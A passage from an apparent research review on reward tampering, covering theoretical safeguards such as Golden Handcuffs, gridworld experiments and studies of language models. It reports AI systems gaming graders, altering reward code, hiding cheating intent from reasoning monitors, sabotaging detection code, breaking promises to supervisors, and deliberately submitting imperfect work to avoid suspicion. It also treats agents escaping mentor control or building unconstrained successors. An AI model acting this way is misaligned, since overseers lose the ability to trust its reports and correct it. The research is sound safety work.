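Caution also blocks useful novelty. If a result requires more skill than any mentor has, reaching it is a new event, and a Golden Handcuffs agent with a large enough L will not be the first to reach it. Designers could add bolder mentors, but would have to establish that those are safe too. A smaller L permits more novelty, both useful and harmful.

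None of the agents with very broad priors is practical. No computer can evaluate the universal prior of the Golden Handcuffs agent, or decide exactly when its safety trigger applies. Cohen and Hutter's version can use models with limited computing time, but it is far too slow. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate this kind of prior well enough to adapt the method, but nobody has shown this. Cohen said in the Hear This Idea interview that putting pessimistic reinforcement learning into practice was "tricky", even with a fairly simple statistical model of the world.

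An agent might also try to escape the mentor's control. The optimising policy plans as though a mentor takeover will never happen, so it has no direct reason to prevent one. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with an agent designed to plan as though its off switch did nothing. If that agent learned that people expected the switch to work, it might find that using the switch led to lower reward and try to persuade them or gain power over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust because the agent's own expectations trigger the takeover.

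### Whether tampering is a simple event

In both safety theorems, an event is a property of the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. A program that can recognise this property must exist, but nobody has to write the property down. The program must be fast enough in Cohen and Hutter's theorem and short in Ebtekar and Cohen's.

Some acts of tampering fit this description. For example, the event "the reward has been exactly 1 for 100 steps in a row" takes few bits to recognise. If L is large enough, a mentor takes over the first time this happens and can inspect the sensor. The mentor would also interrupt a robot that got those rewards by cleaning perfectly, although the robot could soon resume.

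The test with the sheet of paper is also likely to be new. In the camera example, it raised the expected reward from 800.8 to 820. Suppose the agent considers it possible that the test leads to a reward of −99 at each of the 1,000 remaining steps. If it puts the chance of this above about 0.019 per cent, or one in 5,200, it no longer has an incentive to run the test, even though it still takes the proximal model seriously.

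Tampering in general is harder to capture because a definition such as "the observed reward no longer matches what the designers intend" refers to the true reward, which may take a very long program to describe and may leave no trace in the agent's record. An agent could also tamper gradually, for example by flattering its owner slightly more each week. It might call in a mentor at some of these steps, but a mentor who takes over briefly may see nothing wrong and hand back control.

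Precedents can weaken the protection as well. If a mentor once knocks the camera and the reward jumps to 1, that event is no longer unprecedented, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem stops applying to it. The protection in Golden Handcuffs fades more slowly. The optimising policy can cause E for the nth time only if

$$n \log_2^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If L is 1,000 times what the first occurrence requires, the policy cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences. But once mentors have caused enough accidents, an agent that maximises observed reward can repeat them on purpose.

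Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and that a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop it. If a short program can recognise the building of a successor, a large enough L prevents the optimising policy from being the first to do it. If the successor looks like other software the agent has written, the theorem may offer no protection.

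## Experiments with small reinforcement learning agents

Experiments can show whether an ordinary learning algorithm, rather than an idealised agent, learns to tamper, and whether a remedy still works when implemented. Researchers have mostly run these experiments in small simulated worlds, where they can measure the true reward while hiding it from the agent.

### Quantilisation on 25 tiles

In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles. At each of a million steps, the agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stays put. The grid has one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9 that the agent observes correctly. One corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and every empty tile gives 0.1. The table shows the average true reward per step over 100 runs. The last row shows what an agent would earn on average by picking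 one of the goal or corrupt tiles at random, with equal chances, and staying on it.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
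| Even choice | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in every version because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agents had similar observed reward but much higher true reward, close to what an even choice would give. These rewards are averages over runs. With four goal tiles and a threshold of 0.8, the variation between runs is consistent with about 85 runs ending on a goal tile and 15 on the corrupt one.

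The results with one goal tile do not fit the theory. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the same two tiles should qualify under each, and the agent should have an even chance of choosing the good one. At a threshold of 0.8, the bound δ(1 − q/n) guarantees a true reward of at least 0.4, but the measured average was 0.049. The programmed agent must have ended up on the corrupt tile in about 95 of the 100 runs, so it cannot have been choosing evenly as the theorem requires. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

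### An agent that would rather not ask

Armstrong and colleagues turned the child's choice of career into a small grid. The agent starts between its parents, with the father one square away and the mother two. Money lies on one side and a stethoscope on the other. Taking the money gives 10 under the banker reward function, taking the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor reward function, and each step subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines which reward function applies. Until then, the agent gives each one a weight of one half.

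The standard agent learns its reward function in this way. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give, whether or not it asks her, and the experiment treats that answer as correct. Armstrong and colleagues trained both with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each prior. The table gives the values of the policies they learned.

| Prior | Standard agent's policy | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
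|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them, even though it could already predict their answer. Asking would leave it with a reward function that gives at most 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays uncertain and can count half of the banker's reward of 10.

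The counterfactual agent's better scores follow from the set-up, since it maximises the same reward function that the experiment uses to judge it. The standard agent's behaviour is more informative, because Q-learning doesn't reason about how its goals are formed, yet it learned not to ask the question. The experimenters made this easy by building the learning process into the problem, which has only 36 states (12 squares combined with three possible beliefs about the right career). An agent that learned its goals from conversation would have to discover for itself which questions to avoid.

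### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In these grids, the experimenters decided in advance where feedback would go wrong. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform in which the agent can corrupt feedback by moving objects. The agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world and receives its reward only through a pair of blocks. At each step, a program moves one block so that its distance from the other, along one axis, represents the reward. The agent then reads that distance.

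The agent can pick up or throw either block. If it moves the block that the program adjusts, the next reading is wrong. If it moves the other block, all later readings are wrong, because the program still measures from where that block originally stood. The platform records the difference between the value written and the value read, but deliberate tampering and clumsiness can both produce a difference, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing an agent with a baseline.

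Uesato and colleagues used the platform to test decoupled approval, in which the agent takes one action but learns from a rating of a second, independently drawn action. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a door was worth 10. Collecting the large apple ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the written and read values ever differed by more than 10.

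| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning with the correction | 12% | 11.9 |
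| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with the secure channel gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent rate roughly measures accidental corruption. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. The ordinary agent that received its reward through the blocks went straight to them and ignored the apples.

Approval feedback accounted for much of the improvement even without decoupling. Because these agents do not plan ahead, they had no reason to seek out the blocks. They gathered apples until their route took them past a block, and then picked it up or threw it. Decoupling made this less frequent. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, but tampering rates for the approval agents varied by less than 3 per cent between runs, so the differences are probably not due to chance.

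The experiment met one of the theory's assumptions by design. A network trained with secure access to the true reward gave the ratings, so approval was accurate until the blocks corrupted it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that another assumption, that corruption affects every query equally, may not hold in this world. In that respect, the agents did better than the theorem guarantees.

The tampering detector was a network trained on labelled examples. It detected every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that was not in its training data. Uesato and colleagues then penalised a new agent whenever the detector flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if the detector's confidence was high. The new agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering an early end in 46 per cent of episodes. A detector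 that works well on finished agents can therefore fail as a training signal, and designers who see no warnings may then conclude that the problem has gone away.

Kumar and colleagues also describe an agent that learned by imitating demonstrations sent through the blocks. It could in theory have fixed a block in place to make the demonstrations easier to predict, but it left the blocks alone and gathered apples.

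### Checking an experience before learning from it

Current-reward-function optimisation remained a proposal on paper until Opryshko and colleagues turned it into a working method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL). It applies to learners that store their experiences and train on samples from the store. Each experience records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. MCVL treats a new experience as a possible change to what the agent values, and tests it before storing it:

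1. It copies the agent twice and trains both copies for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
2. It simulates how each copy would then behave, and scores that behaviour with the agent's present reward model and value estimates.
3. It stores the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

To save time, MCVL runs the test only when the observed reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction.

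In one test world, the agent is supposed to move a box up, but a cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5. Collecting this reward repeatedly moves the box down, and a copy of the agent that has learned from the false reward starts doing this. MCVL scores the copy with the agent's current reward model, which comes from a version of the world without the cell and rewards moving the box up. The copy scores worse, so MCVL discards the experience.

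The test requires training the copies for many steps. It was unreliable when Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single training step, because the policy changes only once the agent's value estimates are higher for the new behaviour. By then, the change already looks good when judged by those estimates.

The method has a simple guarantee. Suppose the agent's estimate of each copy's true return is off by at most ε. Then learning from an accepted experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out, and MCVL never rejects an experience that would raise it by more than 2ε. If the simulation is exact and lasts n steps, and the agent averages over enough simulations, then

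$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the reward model's largest error in any state, and $\varepsilon_Q$ is the largest error in the value estimates. With a γ of 0.99, 100 simulated steps, an $\varepsilon_R$ of 0.01 and an $\varepsilon_Q$ of 1, the bound on ε is about 1, so each accepted experience could cause a loss of up to 2. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, and losses from many of them could add up. It also requires the reward model to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, including those where tampering occurs.

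Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each. One gridworld was a version of the rocks-and-diamonds problem with a switch that makes each rock appear to be worth 10. One robot, a jointed arm, received a false bonus of 50 if it stayed in a small region for 15 frames. The standard learners learned to exploit the false rewards. MCVL's final performance was close to that of learners trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, although training on the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

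They also tried a much simpler method, which freezes the reward model after its initial training and accepts every experience. It matched the learners trained on true reward in five of the seven tasks, so in most tasks much of the benefit came from fitting the reward model to harmless data. Testing each experience mattered where that model contained errors. In one gridworld, a shortcut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present, and the agent with the frozen reward model learned to exploit the supervisor's absence.

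MCVL needs initial data free of tampering, and without it did no better than a standard learner. In the gridworlds, this data came from copies of each world with the opportunity to tamper removed. In the box-moving world, 300 steps of training on such data were enough. In a world where a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato, the experimenters also had to provide a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes, which amounts to solving the input-tampering problem for the agent.

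Like a TI-considering agent, an MCVL agent protects its current values, including any mistakes in them. Opryshko and colleagues say MCVL would not prevent the circling in the boat race, because a reward model that has learned to reward hitting the targets would also reward hitting them repeatedly.

They also asked whether the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for deviating from a reference policy could do as well. Using the initially trained agent as the reference, they looked for any penalty strength that would favour the policy trained on true reward over both the reference policy and the tampering policy. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, no such strength existed in any of the ten runs. This choice of reference puts the penalty at a disadvantage because a better reference policy would need less improvement, but designers may not have a better one.

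### A capped reward that still derails learning

One might expect tampering to do little harm if it can yield only a small, fixed amount of reward. Metoyer tested this in the experiments with simulated needs. The agent has three needs $h_k$, which respond to seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows over time and cannot exceed 1. The agent's drive D is the sum of their squares, and its reward for a step is the fall in D. When these rewards are added up, all the intermediate values cancel:

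$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

An agent that never solves the puzzle earns at most 0.75, with or without discounting, however often it resets its needs. On 200 sampled layouts of each puzzle, Metoyer found solutions that used one or two resets and always had a return of at least 1.46. But agents with the reset action almost never solved the key-and-door puzzle, and in another puzzle their successes fell from 20 of 20 runs to none.

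The reward for relieving needs helped agents unless they could also reset those needs. In the key-and-door puzzle, with one set of learning settings, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs without this reward, in 20 of 20 with it, and in 1 of 20 when they could also reset their needs.

Depending on the settings, these agents used the reset action on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, while a random policy would use it on 14 per cent, so it would be misleading to say that they simply learned to tamper. In Metoyer's untested explanation, a nearly random agent already resets its needs so often that it collects most of the available relief, and these frequent small rewards may then drown out the rare reward for finishing.

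Charging the agent for each reset restored the task:

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

On a smaller grid that allowed exact calculation, the optimal policy stopped using the reset once the penalty for it exceeded about 0.011, roughly the level at which the trained agents began to recover. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at a penalty of 0.1, and the evidence did not support nine of the study's 23 hypotheses. The study used one learning algorithm and did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which might matter a great deal.

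### Beyond the simulation

Ordinary learning algorithms can pick up tampering from reward alone, and some designs reduce or remove it in a world the experimenters understand. But in these experiments the corrupt tile was one of 25, the reset was one of seven actions, and the blocks lay near the apples, so the trained agents could stumble on a false reward and then learn to repeat whatever had produced it. None had to work out from a model of the world that an untried action would raise its reward, as Cohen's agent does before it holds up the sheet of paper. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the bounds on when a Bayesian agent would test its reward channel.

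Kumar and colleagues discuss what makes tampering easier for an agent to discover. One factor is how much a single action can do. An agent that gives instructions to other systems might start a long series of tampering steps with one command, even if random movements would never produce that series. Another factor is how closely the task involves the source of feedback. An agent that talks to its supervisor has more chances to influence ratings by accident than one that handles inanimate objects. Isolating the feedback or collecting all of it before the agent acts makes tampering harder, while greater capability makes it easier. Experimenters fix all these factors when they build a small world, so a tampering rate of 78 per cent in one world is weak evidence of the rate in another.

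The remedies also relied on things the experimenters could provide because they had built the world, such as ratings based on the true reward, data known to be free of tampering, and a simulation the bucket could not fool. For a real task, someone would have to obtain these without access to the true reward. Kumar and colleagues propose REALab as a "unit test", a basic check to run before using a design elsewhere. Tampering there shows that a design is faulty, but a design that passes could still fail where its feedback is less accurate or its opportunities to tamper are different.

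## Evidence from language models

Most proofs about tampering concern an agent that maximises reward, but developers do not program language models to do that. They first train a model to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. Researchers disagree about whether this training produces a model that acts for the sake of the score.

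### Whether reward becomes the goal

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen responds to the AI researcher Alex Turner's 2022 objection that reward changes a policy without becoming what the policy pursues. The interviewers illustrate his argument with dogs. A dog that gets treats for doing tricks may come to want treats. But if a breeder breeds from the dog in each litter that does a task best, the later dogs will do the task well without ever learning that anyone was selecting them.

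On this view, reinforcement learning is more like breeding. Suppose a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin. It was presumably attending to rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the habits that led it to tidy up. If it later discovers a button that delivers reward, it has no habit of seeking reward that would lead it to press the button. It may even avoid the button, because it now cares about tidying, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead. The TI-considering agent protects its present reward function for the same reason.

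Proofs that a learning algorithm converges on the reward-maximising policy don't refute the objection, because they generally assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A robot that has never pressed the button, and so has never been rewarded for pressing it, doesn't meet that assumption.

Cohen thinks the dispute is partly about words. Others would say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen would say it believes that reward comes from winning. Both descriptions fit the same program, but Cohen prefers the second because it makes clear how strongly the program must be biased against every other explanation of its reward. Even a strong bias may not help with a chatbot that treats remarks like "perfect, that's great" as its only evidence of success, since it could try to get such remarks without earning them. Cohen also doubts that a system could collect far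 more reward than any person could unless it was trying to.

The interviewers point out that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people have actually lived, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. He argues that a reinforcement learning algorithm with a world model can also train a policy on imagined situations, so it should be quicker to discard policies that pursue something merely associated with reward.

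This works only if the real or imagined training includes cases where reward and the things that usually accompany it do not occur together. One interviewer describes a video game in which the star that the agent should collect is always on the right during training, so the agent may learn to go right instead. Cohen replies that a capable agent that found the star on the left would try one option, see whether it earned reward and adjust. But an agent that receives no reward after training cannot adjust this way, and most language models receive none when people use them.

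Language models also weaken one part of Turner's case. A robot trained from nothing has no concept of reward when its first habits form, but a language model has already read about graders, rewards and ways of cheating. It can reason about its score from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to better scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. It adds that these two properties also make a range of related goals plausible, so a model that seeks high scores does not necessarily care about reward itself.

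### Training models where they can cheat

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, by Denison and colleagues (2024), was an early test of whether a language model would tamper with its reward without having been trained to do so. They trained a model on a series of tasks whose scoring it could exploit, first through political flattery and later through more serious dishonesty. They then placed it in a new setting where it could change the code that computed its reward. It did so in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials, while a model without this training never did in 100,000. Retraining the model to behave well on the earlier tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

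Milder cheating can therefore lead to tampering, but the model almost never changed its reward. A reward maximiser that understood the code and expected no punishment would have changed its reward every time.

Africa and Ting saw much more inflation of reward when they let models set their own. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. There were three versions of the training:

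- The model graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and that grade was its reward.
- The model graded itself in the same way, but its reward was the answer's true score.
- The model gave no grade, and its reward was the true score.

The first two versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. In the summarization task, the true score measured word overlap with a reference summary. When Llama set its own reward on this task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. Without self-grading, both were about 0.20.

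When their grades affected their reward, the models scored their own work above its true score by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. They also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grades had no effect on reward, so the link to reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the inflation on summaries, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. Models that inflated their grades did not always stop doing the task, and Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right.

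This experiment satisfies the assumptions of Africa and Ting's lemma by design, because a perfect grade was always available, always worked and carried no penalty. It confirms that ordinary training can find such an option, but it is weak evidence about the models' goals. The first version did not reward good summaries, so an algorithm that strengthens high-scoring outputs would have produced the same inflation in a model with no concept of reward. Africa and Ting conclude that separating grades from reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate them at this scale. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades anyway, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

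*MONA*, by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), tests a way to remove the incentive for cheating that pays off only at a later step. Its method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action using only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Coding.** A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary training it learned to write undemanding tests, and its reward rose without a matching improvement in the programs. Myopic training avoided this.
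- **Loan applications.** A model had to summarise applications without revealing nationality, and its reward favoured decisions that matched a biased record. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality anyway, and myopic training did not.
- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent in a gridworld was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent learned to interfere with the camera so that it could deliver more boxes, while the myopic agent delivered one.

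Only the third setting involved tampering with a sensor, and its agent was not a language model. The two language-model tasks had just two steps each. The method does not prevent cheating that increases reward within a single step, and it may keep an agent from learning good long-term plans that the overseer does not recognise as good.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model information about ways to exploit graders, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to exploit the graders, and it also misbehaved in situations where it had not been trained to. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the code in 12 per cent of trials. Safety training on ordinary conversations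 improved its behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks where it used tools.

One remedy was to describe exploiting the grader as acceptable in the training prompts. The model still learned to exploit it, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Training rewarded the same cheating with and without this change but produced models with different characters, so what a model learns depends on more than which actions earn reward. This supports Turner's objection that reward doesn't automatically become the goal, although the resulting character was worse than indifference to reward.

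### When the grader and the developers disagree

A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs affect its behaviour.

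In one experiment, researchers train two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. The documents for one copy state that the grader rewards a certain style of code while the developers want the opposite style, and the documents for the other copy state the reverse. The researchers use training, although a prompt would be simpler, because a capable model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or realise that it was being tested.

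The documents include a second authority because a claim about the grader alone would be ambiguous. A model that adopted the grader's favourite style might have concluded that users like it too, or the documents might just have brought that style to mind. Let f be one of two incompatible behaviours, such as one of the two styles. Write $G_f$ if the model has read that the grader prefers f, and $D_{\neg f}$ if it has read that the developers prefer the opposite. The grader gap is

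$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always sides with the developers has a gap of −100. A gap of zero means the documents moved the model towards neither side.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), averages the results over three points of coding style and 14 coding evaluations. Later versions tended to side more strongly with the grader against users, developers and a fictional EU regulation. Preferences between these other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The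 trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

The researchers also tested whether the model's beliefs about the grader could affect its honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

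| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 trials. The late version was honest 91 per cent of the time when it believed honesty was to its advantage, so a test under those conditions would have made it look trustworthy. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

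The gap between the percentages is more informative than either percentage alone. After reading either set of documents, the early version broke its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general, which would lower both percentages.

The researchers checked the method on models whose motives they partly knew. On one point of coding style, the grader gap of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 33 points to 86 after the model was trained to exploit graders. Kimi K2.5 changed far less. Redwood Research, the lab that had trained both models to cheat, also had the impression that Kimi had absorbed the habit less thoroughly. The researchers then trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified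 which authority each version favoured.

The o3 results are the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can make a model act on what it thinks earns reward. But the definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to themselves. The second kind would have no reason to please a grader that had lost its influence. A large gap also does not show that a model would tamper, because following the grader leaves the reward process intact.

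*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A single null result on a different model doesn't refute the findings on o3, but it is a reason not to treat reward-seeking as an inevitable product of this kind of training.

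### Why reward-seeking might spread

Turner and Cohen disagree about what training strengthens, and recent work tries to make that question quantitative. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour will become from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how well the grader rewards it. The prediction concerns GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer pushes the model towards producing similar answers, in proportion to its advantage, which is how far its score lies above the group's average in standard deviations. If a behaviour appears in a fraction x of answers and has a mean advantage of $\bar A$, each batch of training raises its log-weight by

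$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot x \cdot \bar A$$

where κη is a constant of the training recipe.

Suppose that answers with the behaviour score g standard deviations higher, on average, than answers without it. Advantages average to zero across a group, so the mean advantage is (1 − x)g with the behaviour and −xg without it. Applying the formula to both kinds of answer and subtracting gives the increase in the behaviour's log-odds:

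$$\Delta L = 2\kappa\eta\, g\, x(1-x)$$

A behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of answers therefore gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 0.1 per cent takes about nine times as many batches to reach 50 per cent as one that starts at 1 per cent. A behaviour that never appears (x = 0) gains nothing, however large g is.

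That last case is Turner's robot, which has never pressed the button. The Bayesian agent that holds a sheet of paper in front of its camera differs because it can predict that an action it has never tried might bring reward. A language model can also reason about actions it has never taken, but training strengthens that reasoning only after the model has produced it and scored better as a result.

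In the formula, g is zero if trying to do the task and trying to please the grader always earn the same score, and training then favors neither motive. Each mistake in the grader that a model can exploit gives an advantage to the motive of pleasing the grader.

Variety in training may have a similar effect. A trick that exploits one grader helps only on that grader's tasks, but working out what any grader rewards could help on all of them. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough extra variety can let it dominate even if it starts out rarer. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor. This gives some support to Cohen's expectation that better training will produce agents closer to reward maximisers, but only as far as the toy model resembles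 real training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared way to test arguments that are still mostly qualitative. The dispute between Turner and Cohen is one such argument.

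### What developers and evaluators have seen

Researchers designed most of these experiments to provoke cheating, so the rates they found don't show how often it happens in ordinary training and use. Reports from developers and outside evaluators cover conditions closer to normal, but they rarely distinguish gaming from tampering.

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rate might be higher on the research tasks because the model could see the scoring code. Some cases were gaming, but others were tampering, because the model interfered with the code that measured its performance. METR also asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour matched what users wanted, and it answered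 no every time, so it apparently understood the intended task but still did something else.

Højmark and colleagues review evidence from other models in training. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. A model can notice a grader and still do the task properly. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a more troubling case, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

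A model's written reasoning does not show all such behaviour. In evaluations designed to detect reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent, so they must have taken at least some of those actions without mentioning the grader.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intent, so a developer who counted only the cheating visible in its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

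| Evidence | Gaming the grader | Altering the process |
|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues, after training on exploitable tasks | Rewarded in the earlier tasks | Fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials |
| METR, o3 on research tasks | 30% of attempts, including any tampering | No separate figure |
| METR, o3 on software tasks | 0.7% of attempts, including any tampering | No separate figure |

Gaming is well documented, and its frequency depends heavily on the task. Clear cases of tampering are rarer, but there is little evidence that tampering is generally rare. Many training systems give the model no access to the code that computes its reward, so its behavior there cannot show whether it would tamper with that code if it could.

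### Trained models and idealised agents

Like the agents in the proofs, the late version of o3 made choices that depended on what it believed would earn reward. If its beliefs about tampering affect its choices in the same way, the model should become more willing to tamper as it grows more confident that tampering would work. Højmark and colleagues say that, in the limit, a reward-seeker may try to seize the reward process. But their invented documents described only what graders liked, and did not suggest that the model could take control of a grader.

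The camera example supports a more exact prediction that an agent will test its reward channel once the expected gain from tampering exceeds the loss from running the test. Checking this in a language model would require varying the gain and the loss to see whether its behaviour changes near the predicted threshold, which none of these experiments did. The low rate of tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* could mean that the model doesn't pursue reward, but it could also mean that it failed to recognise the opportunity or predicted a penalty for taking it.

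The length of the task also matters, because an agent benefits from a test only if enough rewarded steps remain. A language model that receives one score at the end of a task and then stops learning has no later rewards to gain from a test. If developers train models continually during long jobs, the models could benefit from testing, and the prediction will become more relevant.

The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards applies whether or not Turner is right. It covers every policy because it depends on what the agent can observe, not on its goals. Even a language model whose only goal is its task cannot tell a true reward from a false one if both possibilities produce the same observations. The guarantees for pessimistic agents and Golden Handcuffs, however, depend on the agent actually planning with its stated beliefs and rewards, so training a language model with the same rewards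 would not by itself give it those guarantees.
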